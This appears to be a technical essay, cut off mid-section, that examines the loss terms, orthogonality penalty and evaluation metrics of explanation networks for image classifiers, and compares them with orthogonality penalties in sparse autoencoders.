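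One solution is to divide each activation by its standard deviation before computing Q_k. An error of 1 then always means the decoder does no better than predicting the average value, and q has a similar meaning in every layer. Activations that are zero on almost every image need some care, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation would inflate them. Qi and colleagues don't mention rescaling. They plot the penalty for q = 1 and q = 10, but they don't give the values of β, q and η that their cross-validation selected, so anyone who repeats the experiments has to search for them again.

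### Which activations the module rebuilds

The log penalty doesn't depend on the logit, and it favors rebuilding whichever activations are easiest to rebuild together. The x-features are pushed toward activations relevant to the prediction only because they must also predict ŷ. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee what the early version of the paper says about the sparsity term, which is that it lets the x-features rebuild what is responsible for the prediction and "refrain from reconstructing other irrelevant dimensions."

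Qi and colleagues argue that, with only five x-features, irrelevant information would interfere with the prediction. Their results offer some support, because the full-reconstruction baseline matched the logits less closely than the sparse version on both birds and rooms. But one x-feature is enough to represent the logit, which leaves four that could hold other information.

Suppose 500 of the 4,096 activations respond to open water, each with a variance of 1, and a single x-feature could reduce all their errors to 0.1. This would lower the average penalty by about 0.21, a considerable gain. If water had no bearing on the species, the gain would be the same, but the x-feature's weight in the rebuilt logit would be close to zero. This may be why some x-features had zero weight when Qi and colleagues allowed more than five.

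The shortage of positive examples may worsen this problem. The formula for Q_k averages over all 8,050 training photographs, and only 50 of them show the target species. If an activation equals 4 on every goldfinch and 0 on every other bird, and the decoder always returns 0 for it, Q_k is only about 0.1 and the penalty with q = 10 is 0.69. For an activation with a variance of 4 across birds in general, the penalty is 3.71 if the decoder returns only the activation's average. The module can therefore lower the loss more by describing birds in general than by describing goldfinches. The extra weight on positive examples would counteract this if it also applies to the reconstruction errors, but the published formula doesn't include it.

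A direct check would compare the activations that the decoder rebuilds well with those that most affect the logit when changed. Qi and colleagues don't report this comparison or how many of the 4,096 activations their modules rebuilt well.

They are more careful about the benefit for readers. In the journal version, they hypothesize that reconstructing the layer better may make explanations more effective. Their studies with human participants don't test this directly, because they compare the full method with a single heatmap and with no heatmap. Testing it would require showing people x-features from modules trained with and without the reconstruction term.

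## Keeping the features distinct with an orthogonality penalty

The pull-away term, the last part of the loss, penalizes redundancy among a module's features. It doesn't determine which features the module learns, and similar penalties for sparse autoencoders have the same limitation.

### How the pull-away term works

Take one x-feature and write down its value on every training image. For a bird module this gives a list of 8,050 numbers, and each of the five x-features has its own list. The pull-away term treats these lists as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between each pair:

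cos(E_l, E_m) = (E_l · E_m) / (‖E_l‖ ‖E_m‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists, taken image by image. ‖E‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 0 when the vectors are at right angles (orthogonal) and 1 or −1 when one is a multiple of the other. The pull-away term is the average squared cosine over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

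Suppose there are only three images and two x-features, with values (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine is 1/√50, or about 0.14, and the penalty is 0.02. If the second x-feature were (6, 0, 2), exactly twice the first, the penalty would be 1.

Without the division by the lengths, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every x-feature and enlarging the weights v to compensate. Squaring the cosine penalizes a negated copy, (−3, 0, −1), as much as an exact one, which is reasonable because it holds the same information.

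Five x-features form ten pairs, so if two features are identical and all other pairs are orthogonal, the penalty is 0.1. The loss multiplies this penalty by the weight η. With η = 1, removing the duplicate would lower the loss about as much as reducing the typical logit error from 0.36 to 0.17.

Qi and colleagues took this penalty from research on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun introduced it in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) because such generators often produce nearly the same picture repeatedly. They compared the code vectors of the generated images in a batch and penalised similar ones. Each of these vectors describes one image, while in an explanation network each vector describes one x-feature across all the images.

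### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

In the early version of their paper, Qi and colleagues say they want concepts that are "as independent from each other as possible." Orthogonality differs from both independence and a lack of correlation. A correlation is the cosine between two lists after each list's average has been subtracted, and the pull-away term omits the subtraction.

| First x-feature | Second x-feature | Squared cosine | Correlation |
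|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| (3, 0, 1) | (6, 0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 5, 6) | (6, 5, 5) | 0.98 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | (1, −2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The lists (5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5) are both large and nearly constant, so they point in almost the same direction and incur almost the full penalty, even though their correlation is only −0.5. The pair in the top row has a penalty close to zero, but a straight line predicts one x-feature almost perfectly from the other. In the bottom row, the penalty and the correlation are both zero, but the second x-feature is still an exact function of the first (three times its square, minus two). A nonlinear encoder could easily produce such a pair.

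Subtracting the averages first would turn the term into a penalty on correlation, which seems closer to what readers mean by separate reasons. But either version can cause trouble when two real cues occur together. Suppose the training set is two goldfinches and one other bird with some red on it. A "gold" feature has the values (10, 10, 0) and a "red" feature has the values (4, 4, 4), so their squared cosine is 0.67. Subtracting 0.4 times "gold" from "red" gives (0, 0, 4), which is orthogonal to "gold", and adjusting the weights v can keep the rebuilt logit the same. But the new feature is zero on both goldfinches, so red would disappear from the explanation of a goldfinch and its share of the logit would move to "gold".

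The opposite failure is also possible. Because goldfinches make up only 50 of the 8,050 training photographs, two x-features can be almost orthogonal over the training set but identical on the goldfinches, which are the photographs a reader would want explained. Suppose both x-features equal 10 on every goldfinch, while on the other 8,000 birds one equals 0.79 and the other −0.79. Their products add up to 5,000 on the goldfinches and about −5,000 on the other birds, so the total is close to zero. Computing the cosines on the goldfinches alone would reveal that the two x-features match there.

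Orthogonality also doesn't indicate where in the image an x-feature comes from. Two orthogonal x-features can have heatmaps on the same part of the bird, so Qi and colleagues measured heatmap overlap separately.

### Rotations leave the loss unchanged

The pull-away term rules out many mixtures of x-features that the rest of the loss allows. For example, if E₁ and E₂ are orthogonal and equally long, replacing E₂ with E₁ + E₂ raises its squared cosine with E₁ from 0 to 0.5. But the term doesn't rule out rotations.

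Suppose both x-features have a weight of 1, so the rebuilt logit is E₁ + E₂. Now replace them with

F₁ = (E₁ + E₂)/√2 and F₂ = (E₁ − E₂)/√2

The dot product of F₁ and F₂ is (‖E₁‖² − ‖E₂‖²)/2, which is zero because E₁ and E₂ have the same length. The new x-features are therefore also orthogonal. With weights of √2 and 0, their weighted sum is √2·F₁ = E₁ + E₂, which gives the same logit.

The explanations are quite different. Suppose one goldfinch photograph shows only golden feathers (E₁ = 10, E₂ = 0) and another shows only a red forehead (E₁ = 0, E₂ = 10). With the original module, the feathers explain the first prediction and the forehead explains the second. With the rotated module, F₁ explains both predictions, since it equals 7.07 and contributes 10 each time.

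The example also works with unequal lengths or weights. The encoder can rescale orthogonal x-features to any length without raising the loss, and some rotation of all five then puts the entire rebuilt logit in one x-feature and gives the other four zero weight. If the encoder's last step is linear, the decoder can still rebuild the layer just as well. This is the degenerate solution again, with a loss no higher than that of an explanation with several reasons.

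Penalties on the size of the weights don't solve the problem. The squared weights add up to 2 both before and after the rotation. Their absolute values add up to 2 before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so an L1 penalty on v would favour the merged explanation.

A linear mixing of five x-features has 25 free parameters. Five of them only change the scale of the x-features, which is harmless. The pull-away term fixes ten by requiring orthogonality. The other ten are rotation angles, which the loss does not determine.

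The modules that Qi and colleagues trained didn't put everything into one x-feature, as the two contributions for the goldfinch show. Since the loss doesn't favour this particular division, it may result partly from the random starting weights and the path training took.

### When can features be identified?

A feature is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, apart from harmless changes of order, sign and scale. Identifiability is also a well-known problem in research on disentanglement, which tries to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape, colour and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that recovering these factors is impossible without labels or assumptions about the model and the data. Any set of independent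 factors has infinitely many alternatives that have the same distribution but mix all of the original factors.

The simplest case is two independent factors that both follow a standard normal distribution. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A model that generates images from the rotated factors can first reverse the rotation, so it produces exactly the same images. We therefore can't tell from the images, however many we have, which pair of factors is the true one. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

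An explanation network is partly supervised, because it has to match the logit, but the rotation example shows that matching the logit doesn't determine the division into x-features.

Further assumptions can narrow the choice. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows that classical methods such as independent component analysis can recover concepts that are statistically independent and not normally distributed. The cloud of such data isn't round, so its shape reveals the axes. The paper's methods for concepts that depend on one another need further assumptions about how the images arise. Golden feathers and a red forehead occur on the same species, so independence is a doubtful assumption for birds.

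Sparse autoencoders instead assume that few features are active at a time. In the example of the two goldfinch photographs, the absolute values of the separate features add up to 10 on each photograph and those of the rotated features to 14.1, so a sparsity penalty would favour the separate features. On a photograph that shows both cues, however, the separate features add up to 20 and the rotated ones still to 14.1, because F₂ is zero. Which features the penalty would favour overall therefore depends on how often the cues occur together.

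In practice, sparsity doesn't seem to be enough to determine a unique set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that some features have a close counterpart in a second autoencoder, while the rest are "orphans" whose best match is mostly unrelated. Many orphans were still easy to interpret. If this is also true of explanation networks, a sensible name for an x-feature is weak evidence that another training run would find it again. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, likewise doubt that these autoencoders recover a unique and complete list of features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports more hopeful results from two large embedding models, where experiments found a set of stable features that grew with the size of the autoencoder.

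### Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

The preference for merged features causes two known problems in sparse autoencoders. One is composition, in which a single "red square" feature replaces separate "red" and "square" features. The other is absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some cases it should cover because a more specific feature responds instead. For example, a feature for words that start with E may not respond to "elephant" because there is a separate elephant feature. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a pair of features that the usual sparsity constraints favour these solutions over separate, orthogonal features.

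Several groups have tried to counter this with orthogonality penalties that mostly compare the features' directions. A feature's direction is the pattern of activations that the decoder of a sparse autoencoder adds when the feature is active. The pull-away term instead compares the features' values across inputs, so it fully penalizes two features that always have the same values, even if their directions are orthogonal. A penalty on directions would not penalize that pair, but it would fully penalize two features that have the same direction and are never active together, which would incur no pull-away penalty.

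The features also cannot all be exactly orthogonal. The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model used in much of this research, have 2,304 activations and so allow at most 2,304 mutually orthogonal directions, while the autoencoders typically have 65,536 features. With that many features, the Welch bound implies an average squared cosine of at least 0.00042 between different directions. Random directions average about 0.00043, close to this minimum, so the harm probably comes from pairs that are much closer together than random pairs.

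Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) target these close pairs in *OrtSAE*. At each training step, they randomly divide the features into groups of 8,192, find each feature's largest cosine with another in its group, and penalise the average square of these values. If two of five features were identical and all other pairs were orthogonal, this penalty would be 0.4 and the pull-away term would be 0.1.

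At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 70 active features, the penalty reduced absorption by 65 percent and composition by 15 percent. The results at layer 20 include a comparison with Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features in nested sets:

| Layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B | Standard | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.811 |
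| Average cosine with the nearest feature | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.349 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Removing spurious correlations (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.385 |

The penalty makes reconstruction only slightly worse. The Matryoshka design does better on absorption and on spurious correlations, but it reconstructs the layer less well and takes about 50 percent more computation to train. The composition score is weaker evidence than the absorption score because it measures how well a second autoencoder can compress the feature directions, and pushing directions apart almost automatically makes them harder to compress. When a language model judged how easy the features were to interpret, there was no clear difference between the three designs.

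Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether orthogonal directions make it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. At each training step, they penalised the squared cosine between every pair of features in a random sample of 1,024. They then inserted the autoencoder into Gemma 2 2B and adjusted the language model with it in place. Because this changes the model, their method is less suitable for explaining an existing one.

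In their main experiment, Miller and colleagues used 12 features for male first names and 30 arithmetic word problems. Whenever one name's feature was active, they replaced it with another's, for 3,960 cases in total. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 percent with the strongest penalty, while arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same. In one example, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

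Results on other measures were less consistent. With the strongest penalty, the text after the swap kept slightly more of the original wording than without any penalty (0.773 against 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty, at 0.746 and 0.730. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the test is also fairly easy, because changing a name doesn't change the sum.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use a bi-orthogonality penalty. An encoder also has a direction for each feature, to which that feature responds, and the penalty pushes this direction towards being orthogonal to the decoder directions of all the other features. If the autoencoder processed its own output, one feature's activity in the first pass would then not affect another feature in the second. They hoped that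 this would produce features that combine cleanly, but are unsure whether it does. They read the features from versions with and without the penalty and saw no obvious advantage. They kept the penalty because it leaves fewer features permanently inactive.

### Should all pairs count equally?

Some features have similar directions because they represent related concepts. Features for corgis and greyhounds, for example, both involve dogs, and a penalty that forces them apart may distort both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) therefore encourages orthogonality between the levels of a hierarchy but allows features within a level to overlap.

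Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, objects that OrtSAE treats all pairs of directions alike, whatever their meaning. OrtSAE does ignore why two features are close, but it penalises only each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour, so the objection is only partly fair. Levinson instead trains a second, much smaller autoencoder to rebuild the feature directions of the first, and penalises directions that it rebuilds easily. The idea comes from earlier work in which such an autoencoder broke an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

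On GPT-2 large, an older language model, the method reduced the average co-occurrence of features by 7.5 percent. It also raised a score for how accurately written descriptions predict a feature's behaviour by 7.6 percent, from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6 percent of the matched features scored higher than before. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent. One feature for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The strongest penalty increased co-occurrence by about 3 percent and the reconstruction error by 13 to 20 percent. Levinson attributes this to the penalty pushing directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data. Without an experiment comparing the method with OrtSAE, it remains unclear which penalty works better.

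Jin and colleagues do make that comparison. Like OrtSAE's, their penalty applies to each feature's nearest neighbour, but it grows with how strongly the two features are active across a batch, so it uses both the features' directions and their values. It pushes only weakly on rare or newly formed features, whose directions may not have settled yet. On Gemma 2 2B, it reduced absorption further than OrtSAE did, without worsening reconstruction. Applying the penalty to all pairs reduced absorption sharply but made reconstruction much worse and increased composition. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that even the nearest-neighbour version may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

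## Measuring faithfulness, distinctness and locality

Showing people an explanation is the most direct way to evaluate it, but this takes too long for comparing thousands of combinations of settings. Qi and colleagues therefore defined five scores that need no human judgement. Two measure how closely the x-features reproduce the prediction, two measure how much their heatmaps overlap, and one measures how many bird parts or room objects each x-feature covers.

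### Matching the prediction

With ŷ for the classifier's logit and ȳ for the rebuilt one, the formula for the logit error over M images is:

logit error = (1/M) Σₘ |ȳₘ − ŷₘ|

The error is in the same units as the logits, so an error of 1 is small if the logits range from 0 to 50 but large if they range from 0 to 2.

The other score is the share of images whose classification stays the same. For each image, Qi and colleagues replace one of the classifier's logits with its rebuilt version and check whether the same class still has the highest logit. If a goldfinch photograph has a goldfinch logit of 40 and the next-highest logit is 31, any rebuilt goldfinch logit above 31 leaves the label unchanged, so even an error of 8 counts as a success. On a photograph of a crow, the rebuilt goldfinch logit changes the label only if it exceeds the crow logit.

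### Overlap between heatmaps

Qi and colleagues draw a heatmap for each x-feature with excitation backprop, a method that traces a unit's activity back through the network to the pixels. To measure overlap, they treat each heatmap as a long list of pixel values and calculate the correlation between every pair of x-features over the dataset. With n x-features, the correlations form an n × n matrix P with ones on its diagonal. Two scores summarise it:

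O₁ = ‖P‖_F − √n

O₂ = −log det P

Here ‖P‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and det P is the determinant. Both scores are zero if no two heatmaps are correlated, and higher values mean more overlap. For two x-features, they behave as follows:

| Correlation between the two heatmaps | O₁ | O₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 3.92 |
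| 1 | 0.59 | infinite |

O₂ is better than O₁ for finding redundant x-features. As two heatmaps go from a correlation of 0.9 to being exact copies, O₂ rises steeply while O₁ hardly changes. O₂ also becomes infinite if one heatmap is a weighted sum of the others. O₁ is easier to interpret because it can be converted into c, the average squared correlation over all pairs, using ‖P‖_F² = n + n(n−1)c.

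The pull-away term applies to the x-features' values and not to their heatmaps, so training doesn't directly optimise what these scores measure. The scores can also penalise a good explanation. For example, if one x-feature responds to the colour of the beak and another to its shape, the two reasons are different, but both heatmaps cover the beak.

### Locality as entropy

Locality is harder to measure because it requires a definition of a part. The bird dataset marks 15 parts on each photograph, each with only a single point at its center. Qi and colleagues first measured the heatmap's value at each point. This worked for small parts such as the beak but not for wings, because the heatmaps mostly followed the wing's edges.

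They then divided the rectangle around the bird into 15 regions, assigning each pixel to the nearest marked point (a Voronoi diagram). Large parts such as the tail now scored too high, and the regions took in a lot of background. To correct for both, they gave each pixel the weight 1 − d, where d is the pixel's distance from the part's point, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Heat outside the rectangle goes to a sixteenth region, "context", which shows when an x-feature responds to the surroundings and not to the bird.

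This gives the amount of heat on each part in each photograph. Qi and colleagues average these amounts over the photographs, rescale them into shares s_p that add up to one, and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ_p s_p log s_p

An x-feature whose heat always falls on one part has an entropy H of 0. If the heat is evenly divided between two parts, H is log 2, or 0.69, and if it is evenly divided among all 16, H is log 16, or 2.77. Raising e to the power H therefore gives an effective number of parts.

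The score also depends on whether an x-feature marks the same parts in every photograph, because the averaging is done before the entropy is computed. An x-feature that marks only the beak in half of the photographs and only the tail in the other half has an entropy of 0.69, although each heatmap covers a single part. A score equivalent to seven parts therefore doesn't mean that every heatmap covers seven.

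The rooms dataset outlines the objects, so these regions aren't needed there. The heat on each object is the sum over its pixels.

### Comparing the method with its baselines

The table gives the test results for birds, averaged over the 200 species. Lower is better in every row except the share of unchanged classifications. According to an early version of the paper, the overlap and locality scores use only positive examples.

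| Birds | Full method | Prediction-only | Full-reconstruction | Reconstruction-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit error | 0.166 | 0.130 | 0.198 | 4.002 |
| Unchanged classifications | 99.99% | 100.0% | 99.98% | 69.28% |
| Overlap, O₁ | 0.655 | 0.977 | 0.879 | 0.630 |
| Overlap, O₂ | 2.43 | 4.91 | 3.51 | 2.39 |
| Locality | 1.97 | 2.44 | 2.20 | 2.12 |

Each baseline lacks part of the loss, so the table works as an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what they contribute. The prediction-only baseline matches the logit best, but its x-features overlap most. Its O₁ of 0.977 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.52 between two heatmaps. The full method lowers this correlation to about 0.41 and adds only 0.036 to the logit error. The difference in O₂ is larger, which suggests that the prediction-only modules contain more near-duplicates.

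Full reconstruction also lowers the overlap and improves locality compared with the prediction-only baseline, but it raises the logit error by half. The full method is better than full reconstruction on all five scores. The reconstruction-only baseline has slightly less overlap than the full method, but with a logit error of 4.0 it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction. Its low overlap is to be expected, since its x-features have no common target to predict.

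The results for rooms, averaged over ten categories, are less tidy:

| Rooms | Full method | Prediction-only | Full-reconstruction | Reconstruction-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit error | 1.026 | 0.874 | 1.551 | 4.655 |
| Unchanged classifications | 94.79% | 94.86% | 93.29% | 88.42% |
| Overlap, O₁ | 0.225 | 0.347 | 0.458 | 0.274 |
| Overlap, O₂ | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Locality | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.76 |

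The full method again has much less overlap than the prediction-only baseline, with slightly higher logit error. But full reconstruction now does worse than no reconstruction on both overlap scores, even though the decoder was meant to make the x-features more distinct. Reconstructing the layer therefore doesn't reliably separate the x-features.

The improvement may come from rebuilding only part of the layer, as Qi and colleagues intended, or from the pull-away term. They describe the baselines by their prediction and reconstruction terms and don't mention whether any of them includes the pull-away term. If none does, the full method differs from the full-reconstruction baseline in two ways. Two more baselines would have settled this: the full loss without the pull-away term, and the prediction and pull-away terms without a decoder.

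The tables also give only averages, with no spread across species or repeated training runs. Such variation probably doesn't explain the large differences on birds, but it might explain the differences in locality on rooms, which are at most 0.06.

### Why unchanged classifications are a weak test

On rooms, the reconstruction-only baseline has a logit error of 4.7 but still leaves 88 percent of classifications unchanged. The full method has less than a quarter of that error, but the share of classifications it leaves unchanged is only slightly higher, at 94 percent.

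Even a useless module can score high because replacing one logit rarely changes which class comes first. For example, a module that returns an extremely low logit for every image changes the label only on images that the classifier assigns to the category in question. Nearly all the test photographs for a bird species show other birds, so this module would leave about 99.5 percent of classifications unchanged if the classifier labels the photographs correctly. For rooms, where about a fifth of the test images are positive, the figure would be about 80 percent.

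The full method's 99.99 percent on birds should therefore be compared with 99.5 percent rather than zero. Qi and colleagues add that only one or two images changed labels, but with about 2,000 test images for each of 200 species, 0.01 percent would be about 40 images. The reconstruction-only baseline scores 69 percent, which is worse than the useless module. Almost all of its failures must be photographs of other birds for which the rebuilt logit was too high and exceeded the correct species' logit.

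More recent evidence also shows that an explanation can be poor even when its label matches the classifier's. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested several measures on an explanation that was perfect by construction because it consisted of the classifier's own final weights. When they replaced the importance of each concept with a random number, the top class still matched the classifier's on 97.5 percent of images, but the rank correlation between the two full lists of outputs fell from 1 to 0.13. This test was stricter than the one for x-features because the explanation produced every logit, not just one.

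They found the same pattern in published methods, each with five concepts per class. One method matched the classifier's top class 99.4 percent of the time but had a probability error of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja recommend measuring the error over all classes, which for the birds would mean rebuilding all 200 logits at once.

They also argue that the step from the concepts to the output should be simple enough for a reader to follow. Otherwise a complicated function can produce a good match that the displayed explanation doesn't account for. The weighted sum in an explanation network is simple enough, but a low logit error doesn't show whether a person can understand what the encoder computes.

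For explanation networks, then, the logit error is the more informative of the two scores.

### Does each x-feature cover seven parts?

According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reviewers criticized locality more than any other score. Some questioned its assumption that the classifier relies on small regions of the image. Others asked why an x-feature with a score of 1.97 should cover about seven of the 15 parts, when the aim was to separate "golden feather" from "red forehead".

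The Oregon State group replied that six of the 15 parts are on the bird's head. The heatmaps are smooth, so heat for one of these parts easily spreads to the others, and marking each part with one point makes it harder to assign the heat correctly.

A calculation supports this reply. Suppose an x-feature responds only to the head, with 96 percent of its heat spread evenly over the six head parts and 4 percent spread evenly over the other ten regions. Its entropy is 1.98, almost exactly the reported average, yet a person would call this feature "head" and consider it perfectly local.

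The labels also separate left from right, so if an x-feature always marks the visible eye, its heat is divided between the left eye and the right eye, depending on which way each bird faces. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), which evaluates another type of model on these birds, merges the left and right labels for this reason. Qi and colleagues use all 15 labels.

Crowding on the head doesn't help to explain a score of 1.97 for an x-feature that responds to the breast or the wings, however. And it affects every method in the same way, so it can't account for differences between them. Qi and colleagues themselves recommend using locality only for comparisons:

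| Birds | Locality | Effective number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| One heatmap for the whole prediction | 2.57 | 13.0 |
| Prediction-only x-features | 2.44 | 11.4 |
| Full-reconstruction x-features | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| Reconstruction-only x-features | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| X-features of the full method | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| Single activations of the hidden layer | 1.97 | 7.2 |

The difference between the full method and the single heatmap is partly expected, because a heatmap for the whole prediction should cover all the reasons at once. The prediction-only baseline is a fairer comparison, and the full method substantially reduces the number of parts relative to it, from 11.4 to 7.2.

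The last row is the average over all 4,096 activations in the layer, each with its own heatmap. The x-features are no more local than this average. Qi and colleagues conclude that the x-features are close to the limit of what this layer allows, since many activations already respond to several parts. Combining thousands of activations into five x-features without making them less local is an achievement. But the average doesn't show where the limit is, because some activations must be more local than 1.97, and a combination of activations could in principle be more local than any one of them if what they share cancels out.

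Locality scores are of very little use for rooms. All of them, including the single heatmap's, correspond to 15 or 16 objects. The dataset has 173 object categories, and about 15 of them can lie on a bed. If an x-feature marks the bed in every picture, its heat is therefore spread across "bed", "blanket", "comforter", "pillow" and so on. The bedroom x-feature that Qi and colleagues interpret as "bed" may be perfectly consistent and still score badly.

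The group also considered PASCAL-Parts, another dataset with labelled parts, but found its parts too coarse. It would prefer photographs with hierarchical labels for every pixel, so that an evaluator could count the bed and its bedding as one object.

### Classifying from the highlighted pixels

Another test checks whether the heatmaps mark enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the bird. Qi and colleagues kept the pixels with the strongest response, painted the rest black, and used an inpainting algorithm to fill the black areas from the remaining pixels. They gave the repaired photograph to the original classifier. For 30 randomly chosen species, the classifier correctly identified 88.0 percent of the unaltered photographs.

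In the early version of the paper, they kept every pixel whose response was at least 5 percent of the heatmap's maximum. Accuracy was 84.3 percent with the five x-feature heatmaps and 67.4 percent with a single heatmap for the whole prediction, a difference of 17 points. For the journal version, they repeated the test with the same number of pixels for both methods:

| Pixels kept | Accuracy with x-feature heatmaps | Accuracy with a single heatmap |
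|---|---|---|
| At least 1% of the maximum | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| At least 5% of the maximum | 84.3% | 67.4% |
| At least 10% of the maximum | 77.7% | 54.8% |
| At least 30% of the maximum | 41.0% | 18.3% |
| The top 300 | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| The top 500 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| The top 1,000 | 83.0% | 82.6% |

With equal numbers of pixels, the advantage shrinks to less than one point. The first result probably arises because five heatmaps with different peaks together keep more of the photograph than one heatmap does. A threshold relative to the maximum doesn't correct for this. If the test used only the 8 to 10 test photographs of each species, the difference at 500 pixels is about two photographs.

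Qi and colleagues describe their result as slightly better than the baseline and point out that a single heatmap can't separate concepts at all. This interpretation seems right. The x-features and the single heatmap mark regions that are about equally useful to the classifier, but the x-features also divide those regions into separate reasons.

The corrected test still has weaknesses common to all tests of this type. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. The bird classifier wasn't trained on masked photographs, so it couldn't learn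 such a shortcut, but the outline of the kept pixels may still have helped it.

The results also depend on how the gaps are filled. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. When they filled the gaps with a fixed value, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). When they estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added a little noise, the correlation rose to 0.61. Inpainting is closer to this better procedure, but a different inpainting algorithm could easily reverse a difference of less than one point.

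Kumar and Ahuja object more generally that an image with parts removed may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs. The masking test also keeps the regions of all five x-features together, so it can't show whether the prediction depends on any particular one. That would require removing them separately, as some later methods do.

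### Newer measures of consistency

Researchers have since developed other measures on the same bird photographs, mostly for prototype networks, which classify images by comparing patches of them with learned examples called prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports, among other scores, consistency (whether a prototype corresponds to the same part in different images) and stability (whether it still does with noise added to the image). The entropy score combines consistency with the size of the marked region, and Qi and colleagues didn't test stability.

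A common measure is purity. As *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) explains, the evaluator takes the ten image patches that best match each prototype and counts how many contain each of 15 bird parts. If the most frequent part appears in eight of the ten, the purity is 0.8. In that paper, the prototypes the model kept had an average purity of 0.77, and those it filtered out as too specific averaged 0.29.

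The same calculation would work for x-features, with patches cut out around the peaks of the heatmaps. The crowded head would still distort the result, but now in the method's favour, because a patch there is likely to contain several parts and purity counts only the most frequent one. An x-feature whose peak moves between the beak and the forehead could therefore have a perfect purity of 1, while its entropy would rise. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* also warns that measures with a fixed patch size can assign the wrong part to a prototype. Reporting both purity and entropy would be safer than relying on either alone.

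*ProtoQuant* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds that a program assembles from a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The part labels are exact, which avoids the uncertainty of single-point labels, but the images are much simpler than photographs.

The same work reports a measure of whether a heatmap correctly shows what a feature responds to, which entropy and purity do not test. The measure is how far the prototype's similarity score falls when the pixels outside the highlighted region are altered. For the goldfinch, this would mean changing everything except the forehead and checking whether the "red forehead" x-feature keeps its value. If the value drops sharply, the x-feature depends on more than the forehead, even if its heatmap is compact.

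## Showing the features to people and testing whether they help

A low logit error is of little use to a reader who can't tell what the x-features stand for. The Oregon State group therefore turned the x-features into pictures, then asked some people to sort images using the pictures and others to name what they saw in them. The results depend partly on how reliable the pictures are.

### How an x-feature becomes a heatmap

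Qi and colleagues draw each heatmap with excitation backprop, a method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to locate objects in photographs. It starts with a probability of 1 on a single unit, here one x-feature, and divides it among the units that feed it. Unit j receives the share

P(j) = aⱼwⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖ

where a is a unit's activation, w is its weight, and the sum covers only the units with positive weights. Units with negative weights receive nothing. Every unit then divides its own share in the same way among the units below it. When the process reaches the image, the total at each position is the brightness of the heatmap there.

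Suppose three units with activations of 2, 1 and 4 feed an x-feature through weights of 3, 2 and −1. The products are 6, 2 and −4, so the first unit receives 6/8, or 0.75, the second 0.25 and the third nothing.

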